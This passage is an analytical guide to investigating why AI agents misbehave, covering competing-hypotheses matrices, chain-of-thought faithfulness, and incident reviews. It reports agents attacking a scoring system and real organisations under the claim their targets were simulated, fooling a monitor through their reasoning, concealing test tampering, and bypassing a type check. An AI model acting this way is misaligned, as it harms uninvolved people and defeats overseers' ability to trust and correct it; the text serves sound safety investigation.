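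Heuer's method works best when only one hypothesis can be true. The two leading hypotheses here could both be true, so an investigator would do better to reword them as questions that evidence could answer separately. Would an agent have joined the attack if it expected to learn nothing about the scorer? Would it have joined if no other agent had been involved? Whether the agents believed the attack was permitted needs its own question, because they could have believed this whatever their goal, and the answer determines whether the attack was a mistake or misalignment.

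### The spread of motives among 100 agents

The matrix treats the agents as if they all had the same motive. The labels that Wijk and colleagues obtained for 100 agents, which joined around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, are more varied. The full list is below, and one agent can have several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer's code, information about the scorer, or direct access to it | 97 |
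| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, so the agents had between three and four reasons each on average. At least 86 agents were interested both in the scorer and in solutions or records, because 97 plus 89 exceeds 100 by 86. The matrix above leaves out exploration and resetting the target program. The group discussion in Heuer's step 1 is meant to catch gaps like this.

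The AI analyst's choice of primary motive, about 60 per cent for the scorer and 30 per cent for solutions or records, was also not checked in detail. Suppose the two motives were really equally common, with 45 agents each out of every 100. To produce a 60 to 30 split, the analyst would have to misclassify 15 of the 45 agents that wanted solutions or records, and make no mistakes in the other direction. An error rate of one in three, all in one direction, is possible if the analyst had already labelled the attack as being about the scorer. If it misclassified both groups at the same rate, the scorer's true lead would be larger than the reported one.

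The 60 per cent for the scorer and the 30 per cent for solutions are shares of agents, not the chances that each was the one motive behind them all. A thousand people may move to a city, some for work, some for family and some for cheaper rent, and nobody would expect further research to reveal a single real reason. An investigator could be 95 per cent sure that interest in the scorer was the most common primary motive while giving only a 60 per cent chance that any particular agent from that hour had it.

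The shares may also differ for agents that joined at other times. These 100 agents joined a few hours after the first malicious dataset had worked, when the number of agents taking part was rising quickly. They may have been following other agents more than the agents that started the search for credentials two days earlier were. To explain how the attack began, an analyst should give those few early agents more weight than their number suggests. The later joiners matter more for explaining how it grew so large.

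### Replacing the marks with probabilities

Heuer allows analysts to enter in each cell of the matrix how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. This table shows invented probabilities for three of the hypotheses and four of the items.

| Evidence | Copying answers | Learning how the scorer worked | Gathering access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took private data | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
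| They attacked although they could already work out the flag | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most earlier joint work was on fooling the scorer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| PHASEONE seemed to lose interest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Product** | **0.0108** | **0.081** | **0.00675** |
| **Probability, from equal priors** | **11%** | **82%** | **7%** |

The likelihood ratio for the scorer against copying answers is 0.081 ÷ 0.0108, or 7.5, and against gathering access it is 12. The scorer still ranks first, but copying answers now ranks above gathering access. In these four rows of the earlier matrix, copying answers had three minuses and gathering access had two, so counting minuses made gathering access look more likely. Counting gives every minus the same weight, although one may stand for a ratio of 1.5 and another for a ratio of 4.

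Without the PHASEONE row, the probabilities are 10 per cent for copying answers, 72 per cent for the scorer and 18 per cent for gathering access. The scorer is still the most likely explanation, but the case against gathering access depends heavily on how one explains PHASEONE's behaviour.

Equal priors are also an assumption. An investigator who has seen many agents copy answers in earlier tests might start with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of copying over interest in the scorer. The ratio of 7.5 in favour of interest in the scorer reduces those odds to 4 to 3, so copying remains slightly more likely. The original matrix leaves out such knowledge unless the analyst enters it as an item of evidence.

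### Five quotations from one source

Multiplying down a column assumes that each item adds something new. Suppose an investigator finds five agents that each wrote that Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer. Each quotation is three times as probable if the agents wanted to understand the scorer as if they were only following other agents. If the five came to the idea independently, the combined ratio is

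3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

which turns even odds into a probability of 99.6 per cent. But if all five copied the sentence from one message on the board, the investigator has found one piece of evidence five times. The ratio may then be as low as 3, and the probability only 75 per cent.

The correct rule for two items is

ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

If the second quotation was bound to appear once the first one did, its own ratio is 1.

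Investigators often don't know whether items share a source. Suppose each of five quotations has a probability of 0.6 if the agents wanted to understand the scorer and 0.2 if they were following others, and that copying, if it happened, makes all five appear together. The likelihood ratio for all five is then 3 if they were copied and 243 if they were independent. If investigators don't know which is true, a ratio halfway between the two is far too high.

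| Chance that all five share a source | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 243 |
| 1% | 36 |
| 10% | 6.4 |
| 50% | 3.4 |
| 100% | 3 |

Even a 10 per cent chance of copying removes nearly all the extra evidence that repeated quotations provide. If the agents were only following others, five independent quotations would be very unlikely (0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000), so copying would be by far the most likely reason that all five agree. Repeated quotations therefore add much evidence only if an investigator can show that copying is very improbable.

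This was a serious problem with the Hugging Face agents, which had many sources in common. The 97 tags for interest in the scorer have a second common source, because AI analysts built on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the tagging. If their instructions led them to read any mention of evaluation as interest in the scorer, they would have repeated that error across transcripts.

The transcripts can help because they record what each agent had read before it acted. Wijk and colleagues used this to trace how agents came to set up personal mailboxes on the message board. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July that nobody used. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Later, an agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. An investigator could sort agents' reasons for the attack in the same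 way, giving most weight to reasons formed before an agent had read anyone else's. Quotations traceable to the same message should share one row of the matrix.

### Tests of the method

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, review the earlier experiments, which were small. In 2008, Lehner and colleagues tested 24 people for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They checked whether participants who were more confident in a hypothesis also rated later evidence as more supportive of it. Analysis of competing hypotheses reduced this bias in people with no experience of analysis. It did not help experienced analysts, partly because they were already less biased, and it did not make participants more willing to change their minds. Some people in the comparison group already knew the method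 and may have used it.

Dhami and colleagues ran a larger test with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience in the job. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in the method and then had to use it. The others could work as they liked. All had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve facts about the man (such as his age group and the languages he spoke), and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the Conda tribe a probability of 46 per cent, the Dengo 31, the Bango 15 and the Acanda 8.

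Nine of the 25 trained analysts correctly chose the Conda, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. If everyone had guessed at random, about six people in each group would have been right.

One reason was that only three of the trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained. Heuer's method includes no instructions for using such figures, and the right answer in this task depended on them. A perfect calculation from the twelve facts alone gives the Acanda 36 per cent and the Conda 33, so a trained analyst who weighed the evidence flawlessly but ignored the shares would have chosen the wrong tribe.

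The training did improve some habits. Fifteen of the trained analysts checked how sensitive their conclusion was to its assumptions, and only one of the others did. But just five followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 counted evidence both for and against. In nine cases, a trained analyst's final conclusion did not match their own matrix.

Mandel and colleagues report further results from the same 50 analysts, so counting the two papers as separate experiments would repeat the mistake with the five quotations. The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent in the trained group and 154 per cent in the other. The trained group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21, compared with 33 for random numbers. The difference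 between the two groups could be due to chance.

The trained analysts were much better at judging which facts were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But among the trained analysts, those who judged usefulness better did not give noticeably more accurate probabilities. They seem to have identified the useful facts but had trouble combining them.

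A statistical correction worked better than the training. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across all 50 people. This cut the average error from 23 points to 9. Averaging reduced the error in random numbers by a similar amount, so much of the gain came from smoothing out extreme answers. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it could not do for random numbers. Most of the reduction in error came from combining the answers of just two or three people. People investigating an agent could do the same by filling in the matrix separately and averaging the results, though they would gain less if they all relied on the same AI-written summary.

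Later studies were no more encouraging. Whitesmith reported in 2019 that the method did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants evidence that varied in the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content, as it does in real intelligence work. People who used the method gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those of people who did not.

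### Replies from its defenders

Official support for the method has been stronger than the evidence. A 2009 US government handbook says the method "has proved to be a highly effective technique" when analysts have a lot of data, but Mandel and colleagues note that the handbook cites no evidence for this. They also dispute a 2017 review by Coulthart, which found the method effective and its evidence base highly credible. The studies available at the time were small, and few measured whether people reached the right answer.

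Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* says that no procedure can guarantee a correct answer, and that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. An analyst who disagrees with the result has probably left out something important and should add it. On this view, the matrix is useful because it forces analysts to consider unlikely explanations and leaves a record that others can check.

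The experiment with the tribes hardly tested these benefits. The scenario named all four hypotheses, so nearly everyone in both groups listed them, and the method could not help anyone think of one they would have missed. The analysts also knew that the man had told the truth, so they had no need to look for deception. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, an investigator could easily have considered only the theft of answers and never thought of the scorer.

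Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder, with unreliable sources and missing data, and that they see no reason why a method that fails on a simpler problem should succeed on a harder one. This is a good argument about combining evidence, which the experiment tested, but a weaker one about finding hypotheses, because simpler problems come with the hypotheses already given.

The analysts who ignored the central rule had just finished the training and had written instructions in front of them, which weakens another possible defence, that they were not really using the method. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using the method even after training and repeated instructions. Organisations also change the method. A British defence handbook rightly tells analysts to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were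 true, but then has them convert the estimates into scores from 0 to 4 and add them up. Evidence with a probability of 9 per cent then gets the same score as evidence with a probability of one in a million.

Another defence is that the matrix helps groups argue about particular cells instead of about each other, but there is little research on this. In one study, nine groups of three students all used a shared version of the method and still showed confirmation bias, which was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Since every group used the method, the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

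An investigator of AI agents has better reason to keep the matrix as a record than to trust its totals. Two people who disagree about the Hugging Face agents may find that they agree on every row except the one about PHASEONE. They can then check the transcript to see whether PHASEONE stopped because it had lost interest or because it had run out of budget.

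## What the agent says about its own reasons

PHASEONE may have written down why it stopped working on the attack, and an investigator would naturally look for that explanation first. An agent's chain of thought is often the quickest way to find a motive, but it is testimony, like a witness's account of their own conduct, and can be mistaken even when it is honest.

### What reasoning text can show

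Reasoning text is useful for explaining how odd steps fit together. In one of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5, which had the task of breaking into a fictional company, spent hundreds of actions hunting for a phone number and briefly tried to get cryptocurrency. Without the model's reasoning, this looks like preparation for fraud. Its chain of thought contains a longer plan. A document in the exercise mentioned that an employee regularly installed a package whose name was unregistered on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Mythos 5 meant to publish malicious code under that name. For that it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which apparently required a phone number. The model's later actions followed this plan, so an investigator hardly has to take the explanation on trust.

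An agent's reasoning can also show that it recognised a rule. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The model then decided that the internet was simulated and went ahead.

Sometimes the text also shows that an agent suspects a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the model for UK AISI after a separate incident. In their simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers mentioned such a test. The question may have suggested the idea, so those answers don't prove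 that the model suspected a test while it worked. But the lack of any mention in the other 98 per cent of runs doesn't prove that it suspected nothing.

### How often models leave a reason out

To measure how often a model omits reasons for its answers, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The model's faithfulness rate is the share of switches for which the chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

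*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Faithfulness also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of the hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

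These rates also depend on the grader. Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the sycophancy hints, some graders agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance.

If a model rarely mentions the factors that influence it, the main effect is that not mentioning a factor becomes weaker evidence that the factor had no influence. Suppose a model cites a factor that had no influence on it 2 times in 100 (an invented figure). The table shows how much mentioning the factor, or not mentioning it, should then shift the odds that it did influence the model.

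| Model | Faithfulness rate | Likelihood ratio if the model mentions the factor | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 45 | 0.10 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 20 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 12.5 | 0.77 |

If DeepSeek's model did not mention it, the odds would fall to a tenth of their previous value. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not, they would fall by less than a quarter. A mention is strong evidence in all three rows, but only because the assumed rate of false mentions is so low. Nobody has measured that rate for long agent runs.

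The hint experiments may make agents' reasoning look less reliable than it is. A model can follow a hint without writing down any reasoning, but it would struggle to carry out a plan like the PyPI attack over hundreds of steps without writing some of it down. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to reveal plans than small influences, such as a wish to please the user.

Which text the investigator reads also matters. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Short answers leave out many things for innocent reasons, but an agent's closing report to its user is still a poor substitute for its reasoning text.

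### Text that training has shaped

Training can change what a model does without a matching change in what it writes. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make models exploit hints more often, and the models mentioned those hints less than 2 per cent of the time. When models mention hints this rarely, the lack of a mention is almost no evidence that a model didn't use one.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and another copy of it made a decision from the summary. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. Someone reading the summaries would see faults in these applicants but no mention of nationality, the real criterion.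 Smith and colleagues suspect that the model had acquired a reflex and was not planning to deceive anyone, but they say they would need to investigate further to tell.

An investigator should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the reasoning text during training. According to a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, Anthropic disclosed that this may have happened by accident with Mythos Preview, an earlier model. A technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, and Anthropic was uncertain how much this had affected the model's reasoning.

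### Anthropic's two accounts of the same attacks

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that three models had broken into real organisations. The models had been trying to capture a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the access open. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic largely accepted the models' own explanations, but six weeks later it withdrew part of what it had said.

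Anthropic had identified all three incidents only six days before its July account. In that account, it wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) is much harsher. By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and had searched about 481 million transcripts for others. It now saw two forms of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the action. It said it had relied too much on the models' statements partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

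In both accounts, each model was trying to capture its flag, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the task. Anthropic changed its view of what the models believed, and this shifted its assessment of Mythos 5's behavior from a mistake towards misalignment.

METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. It does not appear to have published findings as of early December 2026, so for now the evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models.

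### What Mythos 5 seems to have believed

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run separately, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion for only three outputs, about 1 per cent of the total. It treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

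Part of this difference is reasonable, because the fresh copies had not seen Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assurance made a simulation 19 times as likely as the real internet, and that a typical output was three times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. After one such output, the chance of a simulation would still be 86 per cent. But after ten independent outputs, the odds would be about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 could avoid this conclusion only by supposing that somebody had built a replica good enough to produce all ten outputs, which would take a remarkable amount of work for one exercise.

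Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief explained the attack. It went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. In one rerun the model wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often.

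Mythos 5 abandoned its original route only when Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet. With that line in place, no rerun uploaded the package by that route, although 22 per cent looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the model's beliefs affected what it did when the evidence was clear. When it was unsure whether it would harm somebody, it continued, which is what Anthropic means by recklessness.

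UK AISI found similar behaviour in its own incident, which its *Incident Report* made public in August 2026. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI was at first more cautious than Anthropic had been five days earlier. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes UK AISI researchers as not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

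Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", and Järviniemi and colleagues examined its reasons for thinking they were simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human maintainer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so the file's likelihood ratio is about 1. The researchers listed 15 types of argument they judged clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models did, so a lack of skill probably wasn't the cause.

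All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless errors should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. But the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, which may have made it harder for them to notice bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

### Similar excuses from other models

The other models in Anthropic's incidents also wrote that their targets belonged to the exercise. The internal research model lost its assigned target when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and then attacked a neighbouring system. Anthropic tested each stated justification by contradicting it.

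| Model | Its reason for going on | What happened when Anthropic contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Signs of the real internet barely changed its actions. An outright statement that the host was real ended uploads by the original route |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, and the neighbouring systems were other targets in the exercise | The name of a real company stopped it within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns. A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real stopped it every time |
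| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Further signs that the company was real made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate of action against the site from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero |

Opus 4.7's excuse had the most support. Its actions depended on signs of permission, as one would expect if the excuse were its true reason. But in reruns of key moments, it questioned who owned the target or whether it was authorised to act only 1.5 per cent of the time.

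Mythos 5 and the internal research model differ less sharply. Both usually kept attacking when the evidence only suggested that the target was real, and both responded to an outright statement that it was. The internal research model also showed bias. It took 31 per cent of the evidence from its tests as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy took 66 per cent that way.

However, while Mythos 5 never checked systematically, the internal research model did run those tests. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment failed, it also gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times during the actual incident, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Giving up forfeits any chance of the flag, so trying to give up is better evidence of reluctance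 than a sentence expressing concern.

### Questioning the model afterwards

Investigators can question an agent about a finished run by cutting the transcript at a chosen point, inserting a question and letting the model answer from there. Anthropic did this at successive points in a Mythos 5 transcript to trace how the model's answers changed. Shortly after the model committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

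The expected audience affected the answers too. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

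A gap between a model's answers and its actions is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four pieces, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

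Mythos 5 may have known all along that it was doing wrong, or it may not have considered the matter until somebody asked. In the original setting and its variants, the models UK AISI tested mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked. Because a model's beliefs shift with context, two contradictory answers might both be honest. A follow-up answer shows what the model can work out when asked, but an investigator needs other evidence to show that it had worked this out before it acted.

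A model's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic often got different answers to "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" UK AISI found a clear gap between words and actions in six of seven models when it asked about harm, but in only three when it asked just whether the maintainer was real. An investigator should therefore ask the model several versions of a question and report them all.

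### Readings of internal activations

In principle, investigators can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, instead of relying on its words. Anthropic used two tools for this, a natural language autoencoder and the template lens. The autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps".

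Mythos 5 may have had doubts it did not write down. Of 234 actions in which it called the environment simulated, 44 (19 per cent) came with an autoencoder description of something real. The template lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, only 1.4 times the rate of 8.2 per cent in matched text.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its beliefs. The autoencoder's descriptions can be made up or have innocent meanings. For instance, it described some of Mythos 5's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the tool may only have been describing the text. To interpret the 19 per cent, an investigator would also need to know how often the tool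 reports "real" when a model is in a simulation and has no doubt that it is.

In 210 answers, the internal research model wrote that it would not attack a real target but carried on with the task anyway. Ten of these answers showed a stable signal of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This rough comparison means little if it used only the 15 other answers in which the model wrote that it would not attack, because at a rate of ten in 210, a set of 15 would contain no signals about half the time.

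Developers now use similar readings to look for test awareness. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, a reviewer with interpretability tools linked an internal sign of test awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. An investigator of motive needs to know how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, and in which direction, but cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates this.

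### A monitor that accepted the excuse

Biased reasoning can also mislead automated reviewers. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, built on a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

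Removing the reasoning can hide an attack. The same monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. The monitor found nothing to flag in that model's tool calls and results. Investigators should therefore have one analyst read the actions alone and another read the full transcript, then look closely at where the two disagree.

### How much weight to give an agent's account

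A reason deserves more weight if the agent wrote it before acting and without being asked. While it had little work to defend, Mythos 5 wrote that a real upload would be wrong. It made one about 1,300 actions later. A reason also deserves more weight if it predicts something else in the log, as the PyPI plan did. It deserves the most weight if the agent changes its behavior when the investigator removes the reason, as Opus 4.7 did when it learned that it lacked permission.

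Investigators should give less weight to a reason that happens to permit what the agent was already doing, especially if the agent never checked it. They should also discount text that the developer's training rewarded or penalised, and text that the agent wrote in a role-play or to satisfy a reader.

Courts and historians tend to believe people who say things that damage their own interests, because few people would invent a statement that could get them fired or jailed. A model usually risks nothing comparable by confessing. Young cites work showing that AI assistants consistently shift towards answers their users suggest, so training may even make confessions easier.

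Some models readily conceded when Anthropic asked follow-up questions. Anthropic told the internal research model that it had explained away signs that the internet was real, and asked whether this was biased. The model conceded at least partly every time. Opus 4.7 first claimed to have authorisation in 75 per cent of answers, but always backed down when Anthropic asked who had granted it. Both concessions were correct, but the questions made the expected answer fairly obvious.

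Anthropic showed the Mythos 5 transcript to two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, as if it were their own. They admitted bias at or near 100 per cent of the time, while Mythos 5 itself did so only about 23 per cent of the time. The newer models' answers may show good judgement about the transcript, but they can't be memories of a motive, because neither model wrote the reasoning.

An unprompted admission during a run is stronger evidence than a prompted one, because no questioner has suggested it. An investigator can test how much a prompted admission shows by asking the same question about transcripts in which the reasoning was sound. If a model admits bias in every biased transcript but also in 80 of 100 sound ones, its admission has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25.

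## Re-running the agent under changed conditions

An investigator who doubts an agent's stated reason for an action can remove that reason and see whether the agent still acts the same way. Intelligence analysts can almost never do this. They couldn't, for example, make the people behind NotPetya release it again with a working payment system to see whether they would collect the ransoms. With an AI agent, an investigator can often put the same model back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one thing in the prompt or the environment. A deliberate change like this is called an intervention.

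Interventions are most useful when rival explanations predict different results. For the coding agent that deleted a monitoring module, an investigator might try three changes.

| Change | If the agent wanted speed | If it misread its instructions | If it wanted to escape monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the module fast | Deletes it less often | No change | No change |
| Drop the line about old logging code | No change | Deletes it less often | No change |
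| Send the monitoring team a second copy that the agent can't stop | No change | No change | Deletes it less often |

Real results are seldom this clear, because an agent may have several reasons for an action and a change may have effects the investigator did not intend.

### Reading first, then testing

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper later retitled *Model Forensics*, describes a protocol in which investigators draw hypotheses from the chain of thought, then use interventions to test what each one predicts. The chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful, since a false lead only means some extra runs, but investigators do need to be able to read it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a monitor that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about an agent would still not be enough, because somebody would have to think of the right question.

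The essay illustrates the protocol with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library to stop anyone from saving new code with type errors (places where a program uses the wrong kind of data). The library was already full of such errors, so the check blocked the model's own work. The model could either fix them all or break its instructions and bypass the check. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs. Its reasoning often included the remark that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

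When the investigators reduced the number of errors to fix, the model's rate of taking the shortcut fell smoothly, as expected if it was avoiding work. If it had instead thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have advised leaving them alone when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

These results make a misunderstanding unlikely, but they don't fully separate unwillingness from inability. A model that doubted it could fix 500 errors would also take the shortcut more often as the number of errors grew. An investigator could test this with a library that has many errors that a single command would fix.

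The investigators then tested whether the model knew that its user would disapprove of the shortcut. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that a model with something to hide would prefer a narrow review. It chose the narrow review no more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

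Reading can also reveal a motive that nobody would have listed. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 a maths test and a note from an earlier copy of the model. The copy explained that it had replaced the hard questions with easy ones to stop anyone assessing the model for use in autonomous weapons. When a form at the end asked about anything suspicious, R1 answered that it had noticed nothing in 46.9 per cent of runs.

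R1's reasoning kept returning to the idea that it was the same model that wrote the note and ought to be consistent, which suggests a motive other than the obvious one, opposition to weapons. To test this, the researchers changed the note's author to a whistleblowing employee and kept the reason the same. R1's rate of concealment fell to 7.4 per cent, about a sixth of what it had been, while the other models' rates fell by half at most. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2 and 16.6 per cent), which is evidence against the explanation that it trusted its own copy more.

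The reason for the tampering also mattered. When the earlier copy had changed the questions for fun, R1 concealed the tampering in only one of 86 runs. This low rate also shows that R1 understood that the form covered the note.

The researchers also regenerated R1's reasoning, rejecting every sentence about the author's identity as it appeared. Concealment fell by 14 points to 33.0 per cent, whereas changing the author reduced it by nearly 40 points. The written sentences therefore seem to account for only part of the effect.

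### Several motives in one decision

In another of Aditya and Gerson's scenarios, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. It found a legal review in the company's files showing that the main customer was a security agency in Myanmar that used the product to track an ethnic minority. The model told the investors about this in 65 per cent of runs. The table shows how often it did so after various changes.

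| Change to the scenario | Runs in which the model told the recipients |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The review contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention that the agent is working unsupervised | 51% |
| The review says investors will not lose money | 54% |
| The review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| The prompt warns that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
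| The company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several of these factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical problem had roughly three times the effect of removing the legal or the financial one. But no single change came close to stopping the disclosures, except taking everything worrying out of the review. Aditya and Gerson therefore conclude that the model had several motives, with ethical concern the strongest.

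The recipient mattered even more. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88 per cent of runs when writing to the company's board, 56 per cent when writing to a potential buyer, 29 per cent for a reporter, 23 per cent for a regulator and 11 per cent for landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model was mainly protecting people who were about to make a financial decision, because a model acting purely on ethical conviction would have told the reporter and the regulator more often.

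Another possible explanation is that the model weighed its ethical concern against confidentiality. The review was an internal document, which a board is entitled to see but a reporter or a landlord is not. An investigator could distinguish between these explanations by marking the review as public, which should raise the rate for reporters only if confidentiality was holding the model back.

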